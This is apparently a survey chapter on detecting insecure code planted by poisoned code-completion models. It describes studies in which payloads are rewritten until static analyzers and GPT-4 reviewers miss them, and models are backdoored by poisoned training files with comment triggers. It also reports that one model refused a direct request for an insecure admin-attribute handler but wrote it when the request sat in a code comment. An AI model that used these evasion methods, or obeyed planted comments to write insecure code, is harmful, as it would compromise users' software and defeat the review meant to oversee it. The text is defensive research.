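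The same lack of context may have contributed to the low vulnerability rates that CodeQL reported in *PurpCode* (2025), from 0.7% to 6.1%, but it does not explain everything. In one example from that paper, Amazon's CodeGuru found code that could exhaust a computer's resources, while CodeQL missed it and reported only a minor problem with a variable. CodeQL may do better on a whole project at the commit than on isolated snippets, but none of these experiments measured that.

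### Vulnerabilities written on request

In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) studied a situation closer to that of a poisoned model. Their models were not poisoned either, but when a developer asked them only to complete a file, they followed instructions in its comments to write insecure code. An attacker might plant such comments in a forum answer or a shared library.

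The researchers wrote 700 small request handlers for Flask applications, covering ten kinds of web vulnerability, and placed an insecure instruction in each. They used 700 ordinary Python tasks for comparison. Ten open-weight models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each wrote one completion per task. Five detectors examined the code: Bandit, a taint analyzer, a set of handwritten patterns, a search for exposed secrets, and the small language model Phi-3. A completion counted as vulnerable if any detector reported a weakness of at least medium severity.

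By this measure, 77.4% to 92.3% of completions were vulnerable when the comment was present, depending on the model, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on the ordinary tasks. The comment cannot explain the whole difference, because the models also had far more opportunity to write a web vulnerability in the handlers than in the ordinary tasks.

To measure how well screening after generation works, Munir and colleagues pooled the vulnerable completions from all ten models and calculated how many each detector would have stopped. Bandit flagged 21.4% and the taint analyzer 32.1%. The paper does not report a combined figure for these two, but it must be between 32.1% and 53.5%. Phi-3 flagged 71.0%, and all three together flagged 78.4%.

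The detectors themselves decided which completions were vulnerable, so these percentages are not true recall. The researchers partly corrected for this by recalculating each detector's score without its own alerts. Bandit's score fell only from 21.4% to 20.7%. The correction does not help with vulnerabilities that every detector missed, since these never enter the calculation, and it cannot remove false alarms from the other detectors.

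The 21.6% of vulnerable completions that got past all three screens must have been labeled by the handwritten patterns or the search for secrets, the only other detectors, which are also forms of static analysis. If the labels were correct, the three screens' rules didn't cover these completions, and better rules would have caught them. If the labels were false alarms, the scores understate how well the three screens did. People would have to review the code to determine which explanation is right.

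Either way, the contrast with Yan and colleagues is large. Their payloads repeated three familiar patterns, while these models responded to 700 different requests, some involving unusual ways of doing harm. In one scenario, a web page passes a visitor's input to an Oracle database's job scheduler, which can run operating system commands. A rule that lists Python's own functions for running commands would miss this code even without any disguise.

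### Vulnerabilities without a rule

An attacker who knows which scanner a company uses could look for a vulnerability that it does not cover. Three of the ten missing rules in the comparison by Yan and colleagues were for one setting in Pyramid, a Python web framework. The setting turns off protection against cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Bandit, Snyk Code and SonarCloud each lacked a rule for it, so an undisguised payload that used it could have passed all three. Snyk Code also lacked a rule for loading data with `pickle`, and Bandit lacked one for building file paths from user input.

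The makers of these static analyzers may have filled some of the gaps since 2024. A new rule for one setting is easy to write, but a general rule for vulnerabilities caused by missing code is much harder.

The missing authorization check mentioned earlier is one example. Suppose a function takes a record's number from the web address and shows that record to any logged-in user. If the records are invoices, the function must also check that the invoice belongs to that user, but if they are public notices, the function is correct without that check. An analyzer that flagged every function of this form would raise alerts on much of an ordinary website.

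Flaws in business logic are similar. A refund function might check that an order exists and that the customer paid for it, but not whether the shop has already refunded the money. The function would pass a test with a single refund. To detect the flaw, an analyzer would need the shop's rule against paying the same refund twice, which the code's syntax doesn't express.

Munir and colleagues give an example in which trusting user input too much has the same effect as omitting a check. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused when they asked it directly for code that lets user input set administrative attributes, but it wrote the code when they put the same request in a comment within a completion task. Programs commonly copy submitted form fields into a user's record, but this becomes a vulnerability when one of the fields determines who is an administrator. The example was a single illustration and not part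 of their measurements.

Researchers who want to count such weaknesses have to use other methods. *Security of LLM-generated Code* used GPT-4o alongside CodeQL to look for weaknesses that static analysis has difficulty detecting, and instructed GPT-4o to report only those it was highly confident about. A development team can also use its knowledge of its own application to write custom rules. If every administrative page is supposed to call a particular function that checks the user's rights, the team can write a rule that flags any page that doesn't call it. The rule would catch a missing check whether a poisoned model, an ordinary model or a developer left it out.

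It is less certain that an attacker could reliably train a model to leave out checks of this kind. Yan and colleagues used only payloads for which rules existed. Tran and colleagues came closer by poisoning models to write code with improper input validation, a weakness that often consists of a missing check. An attacker who plants files in public repositories does not know the victim's refund policy, so they would need an omission that causes harm in many applications, such as a missing ownership check.

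### Combining analyzers

Running several analyzers helps most when they miss different things. If their misses were independent, the share of vulnerabilities that escaped all of them would be the product of their separate miss rates. For the three screens tested by Munir and colleagues, that would be

$$0.786 \times 0.679 \times 0.290 \approx 0.155,$$

or 15.5%. The actual figure was 21.6%, which means that the screens missed the same completions more often than independence would predict. Some vulnerabilities are probably difficult for any detector to recognize. Another likely cause is that developers of different tools base their rules on the same published weaknesses and the same well-known dangerous functions.

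Two analyzers with identical rules would catch no more than one alone. When Yan and colleagues tested disguised payloads, they found indirect evidence that some analyzers' rules overlap. They had altered the payloads to get past Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code, without using SonarCloud in the process. For every vulnerability that SonarCloud had a rule for, at least 94% of the altered payloads got past it too, which the researchers took as a sign that its rules are similar to those of the other three. CodeQL's results differed for some vulnerabilities, and it flagged 38% of the payloads for one of them. A team already using the first three tools would therefore probably gain more by adding CodeQL than SonarCloud, at least against payloads of this kind.

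Agreement between analyzers is also less convincing when they share rules. All five tools in that study had a rule against listening on 0.0.0.0. If all five flag a public web server that is meant to accept outside connections, the developer gets the same false alarm five times. Five clean scans are also weak evidence of safety if none of the analyzers has a rule for the vulnerability.

Tessa and colleagues recommend combining analyzers with complementary strengths and rejecting code if any of them flags it. This policy can only raise recall, but it also raises the false alarm rate. If three analyzers each flag 5% of harmless completions and their errors are independent, together they will flag 14.3%. A team could instead block a completion only when at least two analyzers flag it, but it would then miss any payload that only one detects.

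## Why do disguised payloads get past static analyzers?

A rule matches only if the analyzer can establish a particular fact about the code, such as which library an object comes from or what value a setting has. This fact is explicit in the text of a plain payload. Disguising the payload keeps the fact true when the program runs, but the code no longer expresses it in a form that the rule can match.

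Like some disguised payloads, many legitimate programs determine certain values only when they run. An application with plug-ins, for example, may use a settings file to specify which libraries to load. An analyzer that sees only the code can't tell which libraries those will be. If its rule treats unknown values as harmless, an attacker can use such values to disguise a payload.

### Rice's theorem

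In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved a mathematical limit on what any analyzer can determine about a program's semantic properties, which describe what the program does. Syntactic properties describe how its text is written. A simple search can check whether a program contains the argument `verify=False`, which is a syntactic property, but whether the program ever connects to a server without checking its certificate is a semantic one. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a semantic property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

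The proof for unchecked connections is short. Suppose an analyzer $A$ always gave the right answer. Take any program $P$ that makes no network connections, and build a program $Q$ that first runs $P$ and then makes an unchecked connection. $Q$ reaches that connection only if $P$ eventually stops, so

$$A(Q)=\text{vulnerable}\iff P\text{ halts}.$$

The analyzer could then tell whether any such program eventually stops. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve, so $A$ cannot exist.

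The theorem implies that no analyzer can avoid both misses and false alarms for every program. An analyzer can still be right about a great many programs. It can also avoid all misses by flagging everything it cannot prove safe, or avoid all false alarms by flagging only what it can prove dangerous.

The disguised payloads discussed below get past existing analyzers because the developers of existing analyzers chose to leave out some kinds of analysis. The payloads, which Yan and colleagues published for the running examples, are only a few lines long and contain no loops. The hidden fact doesn't depend on any outside input, so a more thorough analyzer could work it out. Rice's theorem explains why no set of rules will ever be complete, but it isn't the reason these payloads were missed.

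### Why analyzers leave questions open

An analyzer can track what each variable in a program might hold without running the program. For the certificate setting, it could record "on", "off" or "unknown". It records "unknown" when the value comes from outside the code or from a language feature that the analyzer doesn't model. Whoever writes the rule has to decide how it treats "unknown" values.

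| Certificate check, as far as the analyzer can tell | Rule that flags only a check that is certainly off | Rule that flags any check not certainly on |
|---|---|---|
| On | No alert | No alert |
| Off | Alert | Alert |
| Unknown | No alert | Alert |

The stricter rule would catch a disguised payload, but it would also flag every legitimate program that reads the setting from a configuration file. The problem is worse for the template example. Python programs can select libraries and functions at run time, so an object of unknown origin could in principle be anything. If every rule treated such objects as suspicious, a single line could set off dozens of alerts.

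An analyzer could also model more of the language, so fewer values remain unknown. This takes time, because the analyzer may have to track different values for different paths through the program. Twenty independent two-way branches give about a million paths. A scanner like CodeShield, which has a fraction of a second per completion, cannot examine them all.

For these reasons, practical analyzers deliberately ignore some dynamic features. This works well for honest mistakes, since a developer who turns off certificate checks has no reason to hide it and usually writes `verify=False`. But an attacker can evade the analyzer by writing the vulnerability with the features it ignores.

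### Fifteen vulnerabilities and five analyzers

Yan and colleagues made disguised payloads by having a language model rewrite known vulnerabilities until selected analyzers stopped flagging them. They used 15 vulnerabilities, five for each of the three detection methods described earlier (string matching, constant analysis and dataflow analysis). For each vulnerability they collected 50 payloads, ten from each of five runs.

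The researchers selected payloads using Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code, and discarded every payload that any of the three flagged. This guaranteed the reported 100% pass rate against those analyzers. The researchers did not use SonarCloud or CodeQL for selection, so the results from those two are more informative.

SonarCloud had rules for 13 of the vulnerabilities and flagged 5 of the 650 payloads, missing 94% to 100% for each vulnerability. CodeQL flagged 46 of 750 payloads, or about 6%, and missed 62% to 100% for each vulnerability. It flagged none for eight of the vulnerabilities, including the server that listens on every interface. It flagged four of the 50 template payloads and one of the 50 that disable certificate checks.

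More than half of CodeQL's alerts came from two vulnerabilities. It flagged 19 of the 50 payloads that make a program trust unknown servers over SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, and 9 of the 50 that create a cryptographic key that is too short. CodeQL can follow data across functions, but this gave it no clear advantage in the dataflow group, where one might expect it to help. It flagged 13 of the 250 payloads in that group, compared with 10 in the constant group and 23 in the string group. This comparison is rough because the groups are based on how Semgrep detects each vulnerability, and CodeQL may use a different method. Even so, following data further helps little if the analyzer cannot tell what the data is.

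Rewriting the payloads changed relatively little of their code. The researchers compared the syntax trees of the original and rewritten versions on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was between 0.60 and 0.92, depending on the vulnerability, and 0.84 for the template payload. A small change is enough to get past an analyzer's rule if it affects the one fact that the rule checks.

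### How much selection matters

In a separate experiment, Yan and colleagues measured pass rates for all rewritten versions of the three running examples, including those that the analyzers used for selection caught. The last column shows the CodeQL result from the main experiment, which kept only payloads that had passed those three analyzers. All figures are percentages.

| Vulnerability | Semgrep | Snyk Code | Bandit | SonarCloud | CodeQL | CodeQL after selection |
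|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template without escaping | 85.5 | 85.5 | 100 | 100 | 61.8 | 92 |
| Disabled certificate check | 89.7 | 88.8 | 100 | 94.4 | 79.4 | 98 |
| Server on every interface | 84.3 | 100 | 98.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Semgrep caught between 10% and 16% of the unselected payloads, so the language model's rewriting did not always work. CodeQL caught 38% of the unselected template payloads but only 8% of the selected ones. This comparison is approximate because the figures come from separate experiments, but it suggests that a payload selected to pass some analyzers is also more likely to pass one the attacker never tried, possibly because the tools miss similar things.

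The researchers also tried replacing the language model with 20 general-purpose code changes, applied at random. At most 12.9% of the resulting payloads got past CodeQL and at most 31% got past Semgrep, so these two analyzers handled ordinary variation in code fairly well. Some rules were more fragile, and Bandit and SonarCloud missed every template payload even with these untargeted changes. SonarCloud also missed every payload that made a server listen on all interfaces.

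CodeQL was not completely held out either, because the researchers used it to test four versions of their instructions to the language model before the main experiment. On the template vulnerability, the four versions produced selected payloads that passed CodeQL 26%, 54%, 92% and 96% of the time. The researchers adopted the version that scored 92%, and the main results include that same figure, so the reported rate is probably somewhat higher than an attacker without access to CodeQL would achieve.

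The wide range also shows how much the pass rate depends on the attacker's skill. With the least effective instructions, CodeQL caught 74% of payloads for the same vulnerability. The researchers who got 92% of payloads past CodeQL had studied how analyzers detect 247 vulnerabilities, and a less knowledgeable attacker might do much worse.

### What counted as evasion

Yan and colleagues state that their attack fully bypasses detection. In the main experiment, a payload counted as evading an analyzer if the rule that flagged the original code no longer flagged the rewritten version, even if the analyzer raised a different alert on the same line. A developer who saw such an alert might have looked more closely and rejected the code.

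The researchers recognized this problem and ran a second test. They rewrote 30 randomly chosen vulnerabilities to get past all five analyzers, then scanned the results with each tool's full set of rules. They report that the rewriting triggered no new alerts. They attribute this to the limited number of rules in each set and to their use of standard language features, which are not in themselves signs of a vulnerability.

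This makes the claim considerably stronger, but the test was small. The paper gives the outcome without a breakdown by analyzer. If the researchers tested one payload per vulnerability, finding no alerts in 30 cases is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true alert rate as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/30}\approx 9.5\%.$$

The full sets appear to have been the tools' published security rules, so a company's own rules might have caught something these missed.

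The claim of full evasion applies only to the payloads used to poison models, not to every rewritten payload. It is therefore compatible with the main results, in which CodeQL flagged 46 payloads. From the full set of 750, the researchers chose payloads for the attack that had passed all five analyzers, so CodeQL and SonarCloud were no longer held out at that stage.

### Whether anyone scanned the completions

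Even if a payload passes a scan, the poisoned model has to reproduce it in the same form for the generated code to pass too. For the three earlier attacks, Yan and colleagues report the number of insecure completions before and after detection, such as 154 and 0. For their own attack, they report only the number before detection, explaining that the number after would be identical because the payloads can bypass detection. They scanned the payloads and assumed that the model's working versions of them would also pass, but they do not report scanning the completions themselves.

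The assumption is plausible because the model evidently learned to reproduce the payloads accurately, and an analyzer will give the same result each time it scans the same code. The researchers manually checked whether the payloads worked in completions for the template vulnerability. Of the 1,291 completions that contained code from the payload designed to evade static analyzers, 97.2% were functional. The figure for the disabled certificate check was 96.1% of 1,234 completions.

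However, a payload doesn't have to be an exact copy to work. The model could leave out part of the disguise and write something closer to the plain form, which would work just as well but which a rule might catch. The code already in the file could also give the analyzer information that it lacked when it scanned the payload. So the reported number of undetected completions may be too high, though probably not by much. Running the five analyzers on the saved completions would have settled the question.

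If the completions did pass static analysis, the attacker avoided detection with little or no drop in the number of vulnerable completions. After one pass through the training data, with a comment as the trigger, the disguised template payload appeared in 178 of 400 completions (44.5%), compared with 154 (38.5%) for the plain payload under SIMPLE. For the other two vulnerabilities, the disguise slightly lowered the highest counts, from 199 to 178 for the certificate check and from 231 to 211 for the server. A scanner that misses every disguised template payload would leave vulnerable code undetected in 44.5% of completions, compared with about 3.9% in the earlier example.

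### A partial replication

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) come closest to independently testing these results in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, a study of how to trace a malicious completion back to the training files that caused it. They recreated several attacks, including those by Yan and colleagues, and checked whether existing defenses could find the poisoned files. One of these defenses was CodeQL, which they tested on the template vulnerability.

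CodeQL missed 53% of the poisoned files from SIMPLE, which contain the plain payload, and 83% of the files with the payload disguised against static analyzers. It missed every file with either of two more heavily disguised versions, which Yan and colleagues designed to fool LLM reviewers as well.

These results support the main finding that disguising a payload makes it much harder for CodeQL to detect, but the numbers differ from those in the original study. Yan and colleagues reported that static analysis can always detect the plain template payload, but here CodeQL missed more than half of the files containing it. The lightly disguised payload passed CodeQL in the original study, while here CodeQL flagged about one file in six.

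CodeQL might have flagged unrelated problems in those files, but if the researchers built all the attacks from similar files, the more heavily disguised versions should have triggered the same alerts, and they triggered none. Differences in the surrounding code might also explain the result, because CodeQL may raise an alert only when it can trace outside input to the dangerous call. The sample is too small to say more, since each of these attacks had 20 poisoned files and 17% of that is three or four files, averaged over ten repetitions.

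The test also covered training files rather than completions. Training files are complete, so they should be easier for CodeQL to analyze than code in an editor. Gao and colleagues tested only one static analyzer on one vulnerability, so the broader comparison of five analyzers on 15 vulnerabilities still appears to depend on the original experiment.

### The value of an undisclosed analyzer

An additional analyzer that the attacker doesn't know about can still miss most disguised payloads. Against payloads selected with three other tools, SonarCloud would have caught fewer than 1% and CodeQL about 6%, with large differences between vulnerabilities. The benefit depends on whether the extra analyzer establishes the relevant fact in a different way from the tools the attacker used.

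A static analyzer always returns the same result for the same code, so the chance of catching a payload applies to each distinct payload rather than to each completion. If an attacker picks one of the 50 selected template payloads at random and the victim uses CodeQL, there is an 8% chance that CodeQL catches the payload every time the model reproduces it faithfully and a 92% chance that it never does. The chance of detection stays at 8% even if a thousand developers scan the same payload with CodeQL.

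An attacker can guard against discovery by planting several disguises at once. In one experiment, Yan and colleagues trained a model on three versions of the template payload. At the highest of the three sampling temperatures, the versions appeared in 59, 43 and 17 of 400 completions. If a defender had written a rule against the most common version, the other two would still have appeared in 60. But each additional disguise also gives an undisclosed analyzer another chance. If each payload has a 92% chance of passing and the chances are independent, all three pass with probability

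$$0.92^3\approx 0.78,$$

so the analyzer would catch at least one of them in about 22% of cases.

All of this assumes that the attacker cannot test payloads on the extra analyzer, which is hard to guarantee when anyone can download or subscribe to it. The researchers note that including CodeQL in the selection process could make evasion more successful, though the process would take longer to run. That delay matters little to an attacker preparing a few payloads in advance. Keeping the name of a popular scanner secret therefore offers little protection against an attacker who tests against all the popular ones.

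A company's own unpublished rules are harder for attackers to test against. They are most likely to help if they check something that the public rules don't cover. For example, a company whose programs should never turn off certificate checks could apply the stricter rule from the table above and flag any connection whose setting the analyzer cannot determine. The false alarms would be manageable if the company's developers rarely had a reason to write such connections.

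## How well does an LLM reviewer detect planted vulnerabilities?

An LLM reviewer does not match code against a fixed list of patterns, so a vulnerability that evades a rule does not necessarily evade the LLM. In 2024, however, GPT-4 missed most of the payloads that researchers had adapted to evade it. Models from 2025 and 2026 recognize nearly all payloads of the same kind, but the models tested on ordinary code also raise many false alarms.

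### From code to verdict

Software assembles the prompt for a review by inserting the completion into the developer's file, selecting some of the surrounding code and adding a question. The reviewer receives only this text. If the prompt omits the Jinja2 import, the reviewer cannot identify `Template` with certainty, but it can often infer what `Template` probably is from its name and how the code uses it.

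A defender can ask an LLM reviewer to find any vulnerabilities in the code (an open question) or ask whether the code contains one named weakness (a closed question). Closed questions are easier to answer, but a defender who doesn't know what an attacker planted would have to ask one for every weakness on a long list.

Yan and colleagues asked GPT-4 an open question, telling it that the snippet was incomplete and that it should report only confirmed vulnerabilities. GPT-4 had to name each vulnerability and briefly explain it, or reply with a fixed phrase if there were none. A program then searched the answer for a keyword, such as "forgery" for cross-site request forgery, and the researchers checked the results by hand. A code editor would need a similar step to decide from the answer whether to block the completion, show a warning or let it through. Some answers don't clearly support any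 of these decisions. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* that models sometimes call code "potentially vulnerable" when the prompt demands one of two verdicts.

An LLM reviewer can give different verdicts on the same code because it normally picks each token of its answer at random, weighted by the probabilities it has calculated. One early token can shift the rest of the answer toward "vulnerable" or "safe". Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation by making the model always choose the most probable token, but not every model allows it. Dahiya and colleagues had to run Claude at a temperature of 1 because its reasoning mode requires that setting.

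A defender can also run the review several times. If a reviewer flags a payload with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, at least one of $k$ runs flags it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If the reviewer flags a payload in 20% of single runs, running the reviewer three times raises the chance of at least one alert to 48.8%. For harmless code that it wrongly flags in 10% of single runs, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 27.1%. Requiring at least two alerts out of three would reduce the chance of a false alarm to 2.8%, but the chance of catching the payload would fall to 10.4%.

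### Inferred purpose and missed details

Language models learn from a lot of code, with its names, comments and documentation, so they can often infer what a function is for. This may help them notice a missing authorization check, which general static rules rarely cover. They can also often work out the value of a short expression that a static analyzer would record as unknown.

An LLM reviewer is less reliable on details, as two of GPT-4's answers in the study by Yan and colleagues show. GPT-4 flagged the plain template payload, but warned that a visitor could insert template code and take over the server. That attack would not work, because the template comes from a fixed file and the visitor supplies only a username. The real problem is the missing escaping. For a disguised version of the same payload, GPT-4 warned that a visitor could read arbitrary files, although the program always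 opens the same one.

The researchers counted the first answer as a detection and the second as a miss because it named an unrelated weakness. This is a reasonable test of whether GPT-4 recognized the vulnerability, but a developer who received the second warning might also have rejected the code, so the study's pass rates somewhat understate the review's practical value.

Irrelevant changes to code can also alter an LLM reviewer's verdict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites experiments by Ullah and colleagues in which trivial renaming reversed GPT-4's answer in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions reversed it in about one in four. Misleading text around the code, such as a pull request description, can bias a reviewer too, according to research that Dahiya and colleagues cite.

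A reviewer may also stop after finding a few problems. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on files containing one to nine vulnerabilities. In C, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 found 91% of vulnerabilities when each file had one, but 55% when each had three. The 32-billion-parameter version's recall fell from 70% with one vulnerability per file to 15% with nine. Models typically found only three or four of nine. A payload could therefore go unnoticed in a file that already has several accidental flaws. Python was the only language in which recall did not fall this way, so the effect may not apply to the three running examples.

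### GPT-4 and the payloads of 2024

Yan and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 detected every plain payload from the three earlier attacks. The researchers therefore disguised their own payloads a second time. They had GPT-4 rewrite each payload, separately asked GPT-4 to judge the result ten times, and kept versions that it usually failed to flag.

The main experiment tested the resulting payloads for 15 vulnerabilities, with 10 GPT-4 runs each. GPT-4 missed the vulnerability in 129 of the 150 runs, or 86%. It missed nine of the 15 in every run, including the server that listens on every interface. It missed the template payload in 8 runs and the disabled certificate check in 7, and the lowest count for any payload was 4. Even for a payload missed in all 10 runs, the true detection rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

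In a further test of 30 payloads, GPT-4 reported no vulnerability for 25. For two, it reported only other weaknesses already present in the original code. For the remaining three, it flagged the disguise itself, but it often flagged the same programming techniques in harmless code.

The researchers then gave the 30 payloads to two models they had not used for selection. Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) detected one, and Gemini Advanced detected five. Both detected the disabled certificate check.

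GPT-4's high miss rate, like that of the static analyzers used for selection, was largely a result of how the payloads were chosen. A random sample of rewritten payloads would have produced a lower rate. The results for Llama 3 and Gemini are fairer, but selection probably affected them too. The study doesn't report how these two models did on rewritten payloads that GPT-4 caught, so it is unclear how much of their miss rate came from selection.

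The second disguise also had a drawback for the attacker, because it made the payloads longer and more unusual, and in many cases the poisoned models reproduced them less frequently. The ChatGPT website detected some payloads that GPT-4 had missed through its programming interface (API), so the researchers made a third, heavier disguise to evade detection there. The table shows the highest number of working payloads among 400 completions, with a comment as the trigger.

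| Vulnerability | Disguised against static analyzers | Disguised against the GPT-4 API | Disguised against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template without escaping | 178 | 185 | 118 |
| Disabled certificate check | 178 | 167 | 117 |
| Server on every interface | 211 | 137 | 125 |

The attack produced 34% to 41% fewer working payloads with the heaviest disguise than with the lightest. Yan and colleagues attribute some of this drop to the limit of 128 tokens per completion, and a higher limit improved the attack's success rate. A stronger reviewer can therefore reduce the risk even when attackers evade it, but this benefit may shrink as completion models write longer passages.

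### Newer reviewers on disguised payloads

Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), including two members of the 2024 team, tested newer reviewers in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. They created 300 new payloads of the same kind for the same 15 vulnerabilities. Half were disguised only against static analyzers, and half against GPT-4 as well. Each reviewer answered an open question, which let it report up to three vulnerabilities, and a closed question that named the correct one. The table gives recall in percent.

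| Reviewer | Static-analyzer disguise, open question | Static-analyzer disguise, closed question | GPT-4 disguise, open question | GPT-4 disguise, closed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.0 | 67.3 | 12.0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7 | 100 | 94.7 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3 | 99.3 | 88.7 | 100 |

GPT-4's 12% recall on payloads selected against it is close to the 14% from the earlier experiment. Its 36% recall on the other half, which only evaded static analyzers, is more surprising. In 2024, the researchers had added the second disguise because such payloads did not get past GPT models. The two studies used different prompts and payloads, which may explain the discrepancy.

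GPT-5 mini recognized the same share of both halves, so selecting payloads against GPT-4 gave no visible advantage against it. The 2024 pass rates are therefore a poor guide to what a newer reviewer would miss. The new test also overstates how well the reviewers would do in practice. It contained no harmless code, so a reviewer that answered yes to every closed question would have scored 100%. The open question was scored leniently, since one correct answer out of three was enough.

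An attacker can also choose payloads that a newer reviewer misses. Yan, Arora and colleagues used GPT-5 to write vulnerable code that GPT-5 did not flag, then poisoned a CodeLlama model with it. Their scanner, CodeScan, still found the payload. It looks for recurring patterns in a model's completions and sends them to GPT-5 mini. It probably helped that the scan was looking for a specific vulnerability. This single attack doesn't show how often a payload adapted to GPT-5 would pass a review based on an open question about one completion.

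The independent study *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models and two coding agents, GitHub Copilot and Codex, in four programming languages including Python. Disguising code often made its vulnerabilities harder to detect, but sometimes made them easier to detect by removing names or comments that had misled the model. Reasoning models did better than others on undisguised code, but disguises affected them more. The coding agents detected more vulnerabilities than the general-purpose models, although some disguises also reduced the agents' performance.

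### Reviewing the output of poisoned models

Recent LLM reviewers have also been tested on code written by poisoned models. As a comparison for CodeScan, Yan, Arora and colleagues had GPT-5 mini search the output of 84 poisoned models, each with about 7 billion parameters. It checked 20 completions at a time for a shared pattern that contained a specified vulnerability. It flagged all 84 models. Judging by the reported precision, the pattern it identified contained the planted vulnerability for 77 of them but not for the other seven. Its false-positive rate on clean models averaged 11.1%.

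This is encouraging, but the researchers measured detection per model, while someone checking code in an editor needs to know how many individual completions the reviewer would catch. The reviewer also had many chances to find the payload. It could compare 20 completions in one request, and the researchers allowed up to six hours of scanning per model. If the scan had not reached the relevant token by then, they supplied the first token of the payload. A developer sees one completion, usually without knowing which weakness to look for. The study does not report recall or a false positive rate for that situation.

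### False alarms on ordinary code

Dahiya and colleagues tested six general-purpose models: GPT-5.4, Codex 5.3, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They used 150 functions in C, Java and Python. Slightly more than half were vulnerable, and the rest were harmless, which made it possible to measure false alarms. Sonnet had the highest recall, 92.3%, but it also flagged 43.1% of the harmless functions. Gemini 3 Flash flagged 45.8% of them, and the lowest rate among the six models was about 15%. False alarms were the biggest problem in C, where four of the models found at least 95% of the vulnerabilities but at most 58% of their alerts were correct.

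High recall means little if a reviewer flags most code. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) states this problem in its title. One correction is to subtract the false positive rate from recall, so that a reviewer that flags everything, or flags code at random, scores zero. Sonnet scores 49 percentage points. The best score in the study is 75 points, from a specialized model that found about 85% of the vulnerabilities and flagged 9.7% of the harmless functions.

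That specialized model comes from SuperIntel, the company behind the study, so its lead needs independent confirmation. The study showed each function without the rest of its program, which may explain some of the false alarms. A reviewer might reasonably warn about missing input validation when it cannot see that a caller already validates the input. The researchers also counted a detection only if the model named the exact CWE, which lowered recall, though an editor could accept a less precise answer.

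When payloads are rare, even a much lower false positive rate would be a problem. In the earlier example, where one completion in a thousand contains a payload, a reviewer as accurate as Sonnet would flag about 9 of the 10 payloads in 10,000 completions, along with some 4,300 harmless completions. Only one alert in 467 would be for a real payload, compared with one in 57 for the hypothetical detector with a 5% false positive rate. Real completions may be easier to judge than these test functions, but the false positive rate would have to be far lower before developers could take every alert seriously.

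Errors in test sets can also inflate scores. Ghanem cites a study by Ding and colleagues in which a model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 68% to about 3% after the researchers removed duplicate and mislabeled examples. So a high score on an older benchmark may reflect familiarity with the examples more than an ability to find vulnerabilities.

### When the writer and the reviewer are related

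A company might use the same model to write code and review it. This is convenient, but the reviewer may miss exactly the mistakes that the writer tends to make. Ghanem describes the effect with a model from software reliability research. Let $b$ be the probability that the writer introduces a certain flaw in a given task, and $t$ the probability that the reviewer misses it there. Across all tasks, the share in which the flaw escapes is

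$$\mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t]+\operatorname{Cov}(b,t),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average and the covariance is positive if both tend to fail on the same tasks.

Suppose that the writer introduces a flaw in 20% of tasks and the reviewer misses 20% of flaws on average. If their failures were unrelated, flaws would escape in 4% of tasks. But suppose instead that a quarter of the tasks are hard for both, with $b$ and $t$ at 50%, while in the rest both are 10%. The averages are the same, yet flaws now escape in

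$$0.25\times0.5^2+0.75\times0.1^2=7\%$$

of tasks. Ghanem proposes dividing the actual rate by the rate expected without correlation, which gives 1.75 here. A company could estimate this ratio by comparing how often the reviewer misses the writer's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from other sources.

Several findings suggest that related models fail together. Ghanem cites research showing that language models favor their own output when they judge it, that their errors become more correlated as they become more capable, and that coding agents working independently often make the same mistakes. He also says that nobody has yet measured the combined effect of having one family of models write, review and test the same software.

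He argues that a model that tends to write a flawed pattern will also tend to accept it as normal. This is plausible for accidental flaws that were common throughout the training data, but less clear for a planted payload. A few hundred poisoned files can teach a model to write an insecure call after a particular comment without changing what it learned from other training data about why the call is dangerous. The model might therefore suggest the payload in one request and correctly flag it in another. Relying on the model to flag it would be unwise, because the code under review may still contain the trigger, and the attacker may have planted text that presents the insecure call as safe.

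Choosing a reviewer from another company does not guarantee independence either, because both companies may have trained on the same public code, including the same poisoned files. The results on disguised payloads suggest that a reviewer's age can matter more than who made it. Llama 3 and Gemini, from other companies, missed most of the payloads selected to evade GPT-4, while GPT-5 mini, from the same company as GPT-4, caught about 95% of a similar set. The tests used different prompts and payloads, so this comparison is only suggestive.

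### Cost, delay and combined review

Reviewing 10,000 short completions with GPT-5 mini would cost about one US dollar. This estimate is based on CodeScan, which sent the model individual code patterns, using about 200 to 400 tokens and costing roughly a hundredth of a cent per request. Including a whole file for context or using a model that reasons at length would cost more. In tests by Dahiya and colleagues, Codex 5.3 used an average of 572 tokens per function and Sonnet used 3,961.

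Delay is a bigger obstacle in the editor. SuperIntel's model took 2.3 seconds per function on a single high-end GPU. The researchers report that it was 10 times faster than Codex and 30 times faster than Claude, which implies that those took about 23 and 70 seconds. Meta's CodeShield usually takes a fraction of a second. The hardware and code differed, but the gap is large enough to rule out long reasoning before every inline suggestion. Such a review is practical at commit time or when an agent opens a pull request.

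Smaller models respond faster, and GitHub's filter for inline suggestions shows that a language model can be fast enough to use in the editor. But Li and colleagues found that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters were much less stable when code was disguised, and that increasing size beyond that point brought diminishing returns. The fastest models may therefore also be the easiest to mislead.

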